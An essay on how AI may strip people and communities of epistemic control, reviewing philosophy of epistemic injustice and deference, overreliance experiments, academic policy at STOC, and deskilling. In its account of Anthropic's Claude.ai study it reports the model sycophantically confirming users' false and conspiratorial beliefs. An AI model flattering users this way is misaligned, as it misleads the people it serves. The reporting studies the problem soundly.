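Unlike pasture, knowledge isn't used up when people share it. If a thousand strangers learn a community's recipe, the community can still use it just as well. So if an AI company copies what a community knows, it is fair to ask what the community has lost.

In *On Epistemic Appropriation*, the philosopher Emmalon Davis (2018) describes two harms that can occur when ideas pass from marginalised groups to powerful ones. In "epistemic detachment", an idea spreads but its connection to the people who developed it disappears from view. In "epistemic misdirection", the idea then mainly benefits people who already had power. Davis calls the combination epistemic appropriation.

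One of Davis's examples is the essay "The Enfranchisement of Women", which the *Westminster Review* published in July 1851 under John Stuart Mill's name. Scholars now widely believe that Harriet Taylor wrote it. Mill had told the editor that he had an article "nearly ready" and did not mention her. Davis doesn't think Mill was exploiting Taylor. More plausibly, the couple doubted that the British public would value a woman's argument for women's rights. Mill later credited her in letters and in the introduction to a reprint, but when the essay was most influential, readers generally thought it was his.

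Taylor still had every idea in the essay, but she lacked the chance to answer critics as its author and the reputation that would have made readers want her next essay. Even if she agreed to the arrangement, her choice was not very free, because the public wouldn't listen to a woman.

Copying can also end secrecy. Davis notes that marginalised groups sometimes resist the powerful by keeping knowledge from them. A community that shares a remedy only with its own members permanently loses control over who knows it once the remedy is in a training set. Podosky (2021), in *Rethinking Epistemic Appropriation*, argues that Davis's definition does not cover every case of appropriation. For example, a group might lose control over what its own word means once outsiders use it loosely, even if everyone knows where the word came from.

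People can lose credit for their knowledge, the benefits of it, its secrecy, or influence over how others use it, even though the objection about copying is right that training a model doesn't remove the knowledge from their heads. Language models make the loss of credit more likely because readers usually can't trace a model's sentences to a source.

### Epistemic injustice and the demand for evidence

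Philosophers who write about unfairness in matters of knowledge usually start from Miranda Fricker's 2007 definition of epistemic injustice, "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". She distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, people give someone's word too little credit because of prejudice against that person's identity. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. For example, a woman whose colleague sexually harassed her in the early 1960s did not have the term "sexual harassment" to describe it.

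Black feminist scholars explored similar ideas long before Fricker, and the philosopher Rachel McKinnon saw a "deep irony" in the topic becoming widely known only through Fricker's work. This looks like a case of what Davis calls detachment.

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, illustrate testimonial injustice with Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured water that smelled of sewage, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic investigators found alarming levels of lead. Kay and colleagues then describe four forms that epistemic injustice can take with generative AI:

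- **Amplified testimonial injustice:** a model magnifies socially biased views from its training data.
- **Manipulative testimonial injustice:** people use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group.
- **Hermeneutical ignorance:** a model lacks the concepts to interpret some people's experiences and misrepresents them.
- **Access injustice:** AI gives people unequal access to information and knowledge.

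Any of these could lead to dispossession, but none of them amounts to it alone. The people of Flint suffered a serious injustice, but nobody took over their ability to see and smell their water. Dispossession also requires that people once had more than they do now, so a person whom officials have never believed has not been dispossessed of credibility. Catala's *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* treats epistemic injustice as a matter of undue and persistent obstacles to epistemic agency, and such obstacles may have always been there. Dispossession can also happen without prejudice. The history society can lose its place to a chatbot even if everyone involved admires local historians.

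Critics of AI sometimes allege these harms without showing that they occur. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, makes this complaint about criticism of AI in healthcare. If a doctor discounts what a patient says because a program's output contradicts it, the cause may be automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, which researchers have documented among clinicians. But on Fricker's account, discounting the patient is an epistemic injustice only if prejudice causes it, and few studies have checked whether it does. The doctor may also be right to discount the patient on a particular point, since the program may be more accurate. Hummel borrows an example from the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov, in which airline passengers care deeply about a safe flight, but that doesn't entitle them to a say in how to fly the plane.

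Hummel adds that even a real epistemic injustice might be worth accepting if the system improves care enough. This is a good reason to separate whether dispossession has happened from whether it is bad, as the case of the clerk with the land records suggests.

Hummel requires claims of dispossession to include evidence of a change over time. Someone who says that chatbots have taken away readers' ability to check sources has to show that readers used to check them, that they now can't, and that the companies have gained control as a result. A survey showing that people trust chatbots doesn't establish any of this. But Hummel acknowledges that the debate over what counts as evidence can itself be unjust. Residents of Flint, for example, were right about their water before laboratory tests confirmed it. A reasonable compromise is to treat undocumented complaints as reasons to investigate, and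 to make claims about how common the problem is only after someone has measured it.

### Agency, epistemia and epistemic risk

The loss of epistemic agency, or control over forming and revising one's beliefs, is probably the concept closest to dispossession. Coeckelbergh's example of Claire, who grew up among racists, involves one-sided feeds and unexplained correlations. He also describes people using AI to target others with propaganda. He compares the effect of these influences to that of a supermarket that puts organic food where shoppers will notice it first, without forbidding them to buy anything else.

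Propaganda can be dispossession because the propagandist gains influence over what other people believe. A one-sided feed, however, may form by accident and reduce people's control without giving anyone else more. Agency in this sense also concerns a person's own beliefs, whereas a community can lose its archive even if its members remain as open-minded as before.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes people handing the forming and upholding of their beliefs to an AI system, which affects how they behave and how their beliefs fit together. This could be the first step in a dispossession, but someone who lets a chatbot form an opinion for them has not been dispossessed if they can still form one on their own.

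*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* introduces the term "epistemia" for "the structural condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". Epistemia differs from automation bias because the problem is supposed to lie in the system rather than in users who trust it too much. It persists even when every answer is correct, because users still receive a conclusion without having judged it.

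A woman who carelessly accepts a chatbot's fluent paragraph about the mill fire may therefore be in a state of epistemia, but she hasn't been dispossessed, because she can still visit the archive. Dispossession can also happen without epistemia. Suppose a county closes its reading room and lets only an AI archivist see the files. Even if the AI weighs every document properly and shows its reasoning, so that plausible wording isn't replacing evaluation, the public has lost the power to evaluate the records for itself.

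The broadest of these ideas is epistemic risk. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) define such risks as threats to people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs, reason soundly and keep the information around them trustworthy. They name three mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It can take over mental work in ways that earlier technologies did not, so that people's own abilities decline. And feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output, can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. Yang, Casper and colleagues expect these mechanisms to reinforce one another.

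*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) has a similar list, which includes collective cognitive atrophy and the spread of "monocultures" in how people gather and judge evidence. It also describes AI systems reporting news that other AI systems then repeat. An error that spreads this way could leave everyone worse informed, including the companies, without giving anyone more power.

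Yang and colleagues also think AI could improve human knowledge to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. Even then, people could be dispossessed. If a country's people learned their history from a single foreign company's excellent chatbot and could no longer research it themselves, their beliefs might become more accurate while they lost control over what they believed. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count this as an improvement.

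### Hard cases

An accountant who has forgotten long division after thirty years with a calculator has lost a skill but hasn't been dispossessed, because the manufacturer can't change the calculator's answers or take it away, and a few evenings with a textbook would bring the skill back. *AI as Part of Self* contrasts tools that supported a single mental function with generative AI, which explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. This wider range of functions affects how much people could lose. Who gains control depends more on who runs the chatbot, which is usually a company that can change its answers overnight. A model that runs on the user's own computer is more like the calculator in this respect.

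Satellite navigation is less clear-cut. A driver who once knew the city lets a company's software choose the route. As long as she can still read maps and road signs, she can switch the software off and find her own way again. But suppose she has forgotten the streets, and the council has removed the signs because everybody uses a phone. She freely chose to use the software each morning, but nobody asked her about removing the signs.

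Her teenage son has never driven without the software, so it would be odd to say that the company took from him a skill he never had. But the city used to be full of people who could find their way around, and it may one day have none. A community can therefore lose a skill because its young people never acquire it, even when no individual loses anything.

Most patients could never read a scan, so they lose nothing when they trust a radiologist to do it, but they do know about their own pain. Hummel discusses the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi's argument that programs like NarxCare, which assesses risk when doctors prescribe pain medication, could suppress what patients and clinicians would otherwise contribute. If a patient's account used to influence the decision, and the software's score now settles it with no appeal, the patient has lost influence over it. Having a person nominally in charge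 doesn't prevent this kind of loss if nobody is able or willing to overrule the software. Kay and colleagues cite a prisoner wrongly denied parole because of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, who stayed in prison even after giving human supervisors evidence for his case.

A scholar who reads German slowly might choose machine translation to get through forty articles. She has the originals and can check any sentence her argument depends on, so she has only saved time. If she also translates a Korean article, she gains access to work she could not otherwise have read. The case changes if her university closes its German department because translation software seems good enough. She can still check the German translations, but in thirty years there may be nobody at the university who can, and the students who would have learned German had no part in the decision.

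The most disputed case is the writer whose books trained a model. A historian whose books were used without her being asked still knows everything she knew, and her books are still on sale. She has lost some control over how others use her work, which is mainly a grievance about ownership. It becomes a loss of power over knowledge if readers who would have opened her books get answers from the model that don't name her. She can't tell those readers which of her sources were weak, or correct a misreading, because they don't know she exists. An answer engine that named her and linked to her books might bring her more readers. Training a model on her books therefore doesn't dispossess her in this sense by itself, but it can make it possible for a product to do so later.

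### Epistemic rights

If dispossession is sometimes wrong, it may be because it violates epistemic rights, or rights concerning knowledge. Hannu Nieminen, a Finnish professor of communication, argues that democracies should treat information and understanding as fundamental civic rights, because people can't take part equally in decisions without them. He also co-edited a collection on the subject, *Epistemic Rights in the Era of Digital Disruption* (Horowitz, Nieminen and colleagues, 2024).

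A memorandum for Sitra, Finland's innovation fund, adapts his framework to AI. Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, list four rights:

- **Access to information:** everyone should have equal access to relevant and truthful information about how AI is developing and how people use it.
- **Competence and skills:** everyone should have an equal opportunity to understand what AI development makes possible and what problems it brings, and be able to protect their own and society's interests on that basis.
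- **Participation:** everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence public discussion and decisions about the values, direction and effects of AI development.
- **Freedom from coercion and undue influence:** everyone should be able to form opinions about AI without coercion or manipulation by those with the most power over knowledge.

These rights concern only knowledge about AI. Hantula and colleagues worry that a few companies make far-reaching decisions that other people can't understand well enough to influence. None of the rights they list directly protects a town's ability to research a 1911 fire. But Nieminen's broader principle could, and the four headings extend naturally to other subjects. If they were extended, closing a reading room would infringe the right of access, and a risk score that a patient can't challenge would infringe the right to participate.

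The rights also cover some people whom the definition of dispossession leaves out. The teenager who never learned to find his way could say that his city owed him the chance to learn, although nobody took anything from him. But none of the four rights protects credit or secrecy, so they do little for the historian or for the community with the remedy. A right to participate would give the historian an equal say in the rules on training data, but millions of others would have the same say, and they might prefer cheap answers to paying for her books.

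## Is it a loss to defer to a reliable machine?

Many sensible people would say that if a chatbot were nearly always right, someone who accepted its answers without checking them would lose nothing important. The argument for this view predates chatbots and is stronger than critics of AI usually admit.

### The case for deferring

Hardwig made much of the case for deference in 1985. He listed many beliefs that he held without evidence, and he was not embarrassed by them. He thought that someone who insists on working out a medical question alone will usually do worse than someone who accepts a competent doctor's answer, so the rational course is sometimes to refuse to think for oneself. Experts also have to defer. Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, about an experiment that no single physicist had the time or skills to carry out. If people could know only what they had evidence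 for themselves, nobody would know the result. He thought it more sensible to say that people can know things through other people's evidence, or that a group can know something that none of its members knows.

His argument doesn't obviously require the expert to be a person. The expert has to be more likely to be right than the layperson, and the layperson needs some reason to think so, which a track record can provide. AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding system, has made over 200 million predictions, and a large share proved very accurate when researchers compared them with data. Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. A biologist would gain nothing by relying on her own guess instead.

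But a system's track record applies only to the kind of question it has already answered. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins and nothing else. A chatbot will discuss proteins, divorce law and a 1911 mill fire in much the same tone, and its success with one of these subjects is little evidence that it will be reliable on the others.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a more radical defence in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. If a chatbot can play the same role,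 someone who relies on it may be using part of her own mind rather than deferring to a machine.

Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and accepts what he reads there without question. But he also wrote the entries himself, after accepting them as true. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that this last feature was necessary, but it matters a lot here, because a chatbot's user has usually never examined the claims it gives her. A company also controls the chatbot, whereas nobody else can rewrite Otto's notebook. That control should worry the user more if the chatbot really is part of her mind.

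In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. He cites evidence that human Go players made more novel moves after programs surpassed them. He also thinks people will have to get better at judging which tools to trust and when, and most critics of AI would agree.

Defenders of new technology also often cite Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a potion for memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory and become forgetful. The defenders argue that his worry now looks silly, so the worry about AI may come to look silly too. Electronic Book Review's *Automation and Loss of Knowledge* objects that there is no definite way to assess whether technology has improved people's memory and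 thinking, and that a misplaced worry about one invention doesn't make the next worry misplaced.

Thamus was probably right that literate people memorise less, but writing was still worth adopting because a library holds far more than anyone could recite. Writing mostly stored information, though, and readers still had to do the reasoning. Someone who reads Euclid gets the proofs along with the theorems and has to follow them. A chatbot can do the reasoning too, so the effects of writing are a poor guide to the effects of chatbots. But Socrates also complained that written words can't answer questions, and in that respect a chatbot is better than a book.

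*Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd's founding document for an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, is mostly critical of AI but gives a fairer comparison. Boyd recalls that Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, and suggests that AI is an e-bike, which can carry people farther and faster or let them coast.

### What a true answer leaves out

A person can believe something true and understand almost nothing about it. Electronic Book Review's essay imagines someone who memorises a book about the future of AI without grasping any of it, and repeats passages whenever the subject comes up. Even if the book is right about everything, this person will eventually use a passage where it makes no sense. Understanding includes seeing how claims depend on one another, and therefore what would follow if one were false. Two cooks may both know that a dough should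 rest for an hour, but only the one who knows why will adjust the time in a cold kitchen.

This difference is real, but it doesn't neatly separate machines from people. A busy doctor may also give a verdict without the reasons, while a chatbot will explain the same point repeatedly. The loss comes when the user accepts the verdict without asking for the reasons. Even then, it may not matter, just as people can catch a train without understanding how the railway company draws up its timetable.

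Boyd separates knowledge that people want as a means from knowledge worth having for its own sake. His example of the first attitude is Mark Zuckerberg, who told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "significant cognitive disadvantage" one day. His example of the second is Frederick Douglass, who in 1894 described education as a means of freedom for the descendants of enslaved people. The contrast slightly understates the value of useful knowledge, since Douglass was also describing something that education does for people. Understanding is often useful because the next case will be different. A voter who accepts a correct verdict on one housing policy without understanding the reasons for it has little to go on when the council proposes another.

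Accountability is a separate matter. An archivist who says that seven people died in a fire can be wrong, but she has a name, a reputation and an employer who may want to know what happened. People who rely on her therefore have some reason to expect care, and they can go back to her if there is a problem. A chatbot has no reputation of its own to protect. Boyd gives the example of Maven, an American military system that helps select targets. A human operator approves each strike, but news reports suggest that the operator has far too little time to verify the information, so it is hard to say who is accountable for a mistake.

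A thermometer isn't accountable to anybody, yet people reasonably believe it. A good track record, such as AlphaFold 2's, can justify belief without a responsible speaker. Accountability matters most where no such record exists and where someone has to put things right after an error. An obscure question about local history meets at least the first condition. Companies could help with the second by accepting responsibility for what their products tell people, but that wouldn't make any particular answer easier to check.

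### A hundred questions

Checking a model's answers improves accuracy only if the user corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 90. A user who checks them, corrects 5 of the 10 errors and overrules 2 of the right answers scores 90 + 5 − 2 = 93.

Now suppose her skill fades until she corrects only 1 error and still overrules 2 right answers. She scores 89 and would do better to accept everything. If her skill faded from lack of practice, she is in a trap, because the sensible response is to check even less.

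Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the user corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. Her score is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This beats blind acceptance only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If the model gets 90% of questions right, she has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. If it gets 99% right, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

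The table below gives scores for three users as the model changes. Two of them check the model's answers, and each overrules 1 right answer in 45, as in the example.

| Model's right answers out of 100 | User accepts everything | User corrects half of the errors | User corrects a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| 90 | 90 | 93 | 89 |
| 99 | 99 | 97.3 | 96.9 |

The skilled user does better by checking the model's answers than by deferring to it until the model gets nearly 96 out of 100 right. After that, her checking adds more errors than it fixes unless she becomes much more selective. When the model gets 99 right, even a perfect checker could correct only one answer. This is the best argument for deference, and it gets stronger as models improve.

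But suppose the company then swaps in a cheaper model that gets 80 right. The user who accepts everything drops from 99 to 80, while the skilled user drops only from 97.3 to 88.2. Her skill lowers her score slightly when the model is reliable, but raises it by much more when the model gets worse. Someone also has to notice the change, which requires checking the model's answers against something other than the model. Not everyone needs to do this, but a community in which nobody can do it has to take the company's word for how reliable the model is.

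The scores also treat all errors alike. Correcting a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together could matter more than many needless corrections elsewhere. And a user who doubts an answer can look it up or ask someone instead of overruling it on the spot. This takes time but is much less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested something close to this example with 46 physicians in dermatology. They built CORA, which retrieves passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to write an answer from them with citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong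 answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

That is a large benefit, but the counts in the paper also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who copied every answer would have beaten the physicians who used their judgment. Those who used their judgment ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, about a third, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, about a tenth. The first share is roughly three times the second, but it needed to be seven times the second to match copying, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

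Keeping a human judge in charge therefore doesn't automatically produce better decisions, even when the judge is an expert. But it doesn't follow that dermatologists should copy a program in the clinic. The questions came from exam-style collections and each had one best answer, and a doctor with a patient in the room can notice things that never reach the program.

Physicians were more likely to give up their own answer when CORA's citations seemed to support it, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Considering the sources was reasonable,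 since CORA was right far more often when its citations seemed to support it. But the study can't show that the citations caused physicians to give way, because the physicians judged the support themselves and some errors may have been convincing in every respect.

### Can people tell when a model is wrong?

Good reliance is calibrated, meaning that people accept a system's answers when it is right and overrule them when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn this from experience. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. For the first four conversations, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer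 every time, for the wrong answer every time, or for each half of the time. The fifth conversation tested how much the students now trusted the model.

Across the experiments, people who found out after each conversation whether they had been right learned to tell helpful models from unhelpful ones. They accepted a consistently helpful model's advice 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful model's advice 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. People mostly began with high trust and lowered it only when they had evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65%).

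The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. Arguing for the truth helped advisers only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. Five short conversations also can't show what happens when people use the same product for months. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and most never find out whether the answer was right, so in that respect the condition without feedback is the realistic one.

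Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, someone hands over part of a task, such as a sum, but keeps reasoning about the problem. Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

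In the first experiment, 359 people attempted the puzzles in a laboratory, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had faced more wrong answers.

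The 79.8% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many people would have given the planted wrong answers anyway, and those who asked for help may have been the ones who were stuck. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because who had the chatbot and when it was wrong were both random. But averaging the trials where the chatbot was right with those where it was wrong gives about 51%, so people did slightly better with an assistant that was wrong roughly half the time than with none.

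It is also hard to tell whether anyone surrendered, because the researchers recorded what people asked and answered, not how hard they thought. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the number. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises their theory for managers as saying that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven puzzles can't establish such a broad claim.

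Shaw and Nave found a way to make people more careful. In their third experiment, they gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. We can't tell from the experiment whether the money or the feedback worked, because participants received both, but the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback was important.

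Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied payment without combining it with feedback. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI's advice would almost always be wrong.

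In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask for its advice. A replication found 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI asked for advice a little less often and got 17% right, but they still almost never declined to answer. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking, as it does above many search results.

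Kalai and colleagues complained that standard tests train models to guess instead of expressing uncertainty. Access to such a model appears to have a similar effect on people. However, the experiment doesn't show how often this leads them astray in ordinary life, because the questions were designed to make the AI fail. Marcoccia and colleagues tried them on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People who have found chatbots reliable had no obvious warning that these questions were different. Trusting a chatbot usually works for them, but it didn't here, and few of them noticed.

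Some people notice a chatbot's errors more than others do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and tracked users' mouse and keyboard activity. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The people who were misled least read the task carefully first, then looked closely at particular passages. Those who were misled most tended to skip this careful reading and paste in whole paragraphs. Careful reading may have protected people, or people who already knew more about the subject may have found it easier to read carefully.

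People can also trust a machine too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which some users resisted a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than people, and explanations didn't persuade them. The dermatologists made the same mistake when they kept wrong answers after CORA had shown them the right ones. The evidence shows that people are often bad at telling which of a machine's answers to believe, and that they improve when someone tells them how they did.

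### Reliance at work and in private

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) examined how people use AI in their ordinary work, which experiments with planted errors can't show. Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. The survey also found that people spent less of their effort gathering information and producing material, and more of it checking answers and fitting them into the task.

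The survey relied on people's own accounts of how much they had thought, and most people are poor judges of that. It took one measurement, so it can't show whether trust in AI makes people think less or whether people who would rather not think about a task are happy to trust AI. It also didn't establish that the work got worse, and thinking less about a routine email may be appropriate.

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this the potential for disempowerment.

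Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. They think this is probably an undercount, since people who later realise they were wrong may never tell the chatbot.

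The details don't fit the usual picture of deference well. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by enthusiastically confirming what the user already thought, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Outright invention was rare. These users were looking for agreement, but others did hand over their judgment. Some asked for the exact words to send to a partner or an ex, sent them, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe risks at a higher rate than average, so training models to please people in the moment could make the problem worse.

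A single transcript can't show whether the user asked a friend afterwards, or what they would have believed without the chatbot. The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% of them came within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so some moderate and severe cases could still have been mixed up. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kinds of people who give ratings may have changed.

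Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor deskilling is disempowering in itself. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. They measure whether people end up with accurate beliefs and act on their own values, so their figures wouldn't include a person who accepts correct answers all day but could no longer find one herself. The low rates are therefore good news about delusion and manipulation, but weak evidence about dispossession.

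### A conference that wants explanations

Theoretical computer scientists now have to decide what they want from human authors when machines can prove theorems. The 99-member programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, debated the problem at length before adopting experimental rules for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve or make progress on important open problems without needing to understand the problem or why anyone studies it.

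The new rules require a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the problem, why the result is interesting, the main ideas of the proof and the chief difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that all listed authors must be human and take responsibility for the work. They may use AI to prepare papers if they disclose any substantial use.

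These rules let an author submit a proof that a machine found, provided that a person can explain it. I think this requirement is sensible. A correct proof gives the field a true belief, and if a computer has checked it, a human explanation adds little to anyone's confidence that the theorem holds. But researchers also need to know why the result matters and what to try next, and a field whose members can't tell one another these things will have trouble choosing its problems.

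The committee's reasons are more practical. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665, even though the rules limit each author to five papers. The committee also wants the conference to be a useful place to meet, and talks don't help if the speaker can't answer basic questions. The committee doesn't claim that understanding is valuable for its own sake, which makes its argument stronger, because even someone who cares only about results has a reason to accept it.

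A video is an imperfect test of understanding. The viewer can't interrupt, an author can rehearse an explanation that a chatbot wrote, and only one author of a paper has to appear. Someone who understands the proof may also give a poor talk because they are nervous or speaking a third language. Authors will hear the committee's decisions on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to say whether the committee can tell from the videos which authors understand their proofs.

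Universities have a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty, who ask departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. They also ask departments to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for instance with a talk at a blackboard. A live talk is a better test than a recording because the audience can ask what happens if one of the assumptions fails.

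Fortnow points out that even before AI, departments were counting papers instead of reading them, and that authors in this field are listed alphabetically, which conceals who did what. He also suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their own research, and that AI would read their papers more thoroughly than hiring committees do. He suspects that departments would feel queasy about handing this work to AI. Judging by the evidence from the dermatologists, they might make better choices if they did, but they would then need another way to check whether the interviewer was any good.

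## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them?

People need to be good at a task to check a model's answers, but they may get worse at it if the model usually does the work. The evidence for this comes from schoolchildren, programmers, doctors and people paid to do fractions online, and it supports different claims for different groups. Critics of AI still often treat the decline in skill as a fact.

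### What each claim has to compare

A hypothetical expert scores 70 on a test of her work before she has AI, 90 while she uses it, and 62 after her employer takes it away. Her score falls by 28 points when she loses the tool, but 20 of those points came from the tool's help, and the other 8 were lost skill. If she had gone back to 70, her work would have got much worse even though she was as skilled as before.

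Deskilling means losing a skill one already had, so the relevant change is the expert's drop from 70 to 62. Harder cases or a bad month might explain that drop, so a researcher would also want to test similar experts who never used AI. If their scores fell from 70 to 67 over the same period, AI would account for about 5 of the 8 points she lost.

Learners can also fail to gain skill they would otherwise have gained, which is forgone skill. Suppose all the novices in a study start with a score of 30. After practising with AI, one group scores 45 working alone, while a control group that practised without AI scores 60. The AI group has improved by 15 points, so a teacher who looked only at that group would see progress and no loss. Its forgone skill is the 15-point gap between it and the control group, and that comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with.

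| Claim | What to compare | Invented scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance falls when the tool goes | The same person with AI and then without it | 90 and 62 | 28 |
| Deskilling | The same person working alone before and after, alongside similar people who never used AI | 70 and 62 | 8, minus any decline in the others |
| Forgone skill | Similar learners who practised with and without AI, all tested alone | 45 and 60 | 15 |

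Skills that people fail to gain are especially hard to measure on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using abilities they already have. Controlled studies can show whether people are learning, but only in small groups.

### Learners who could ask for the answer

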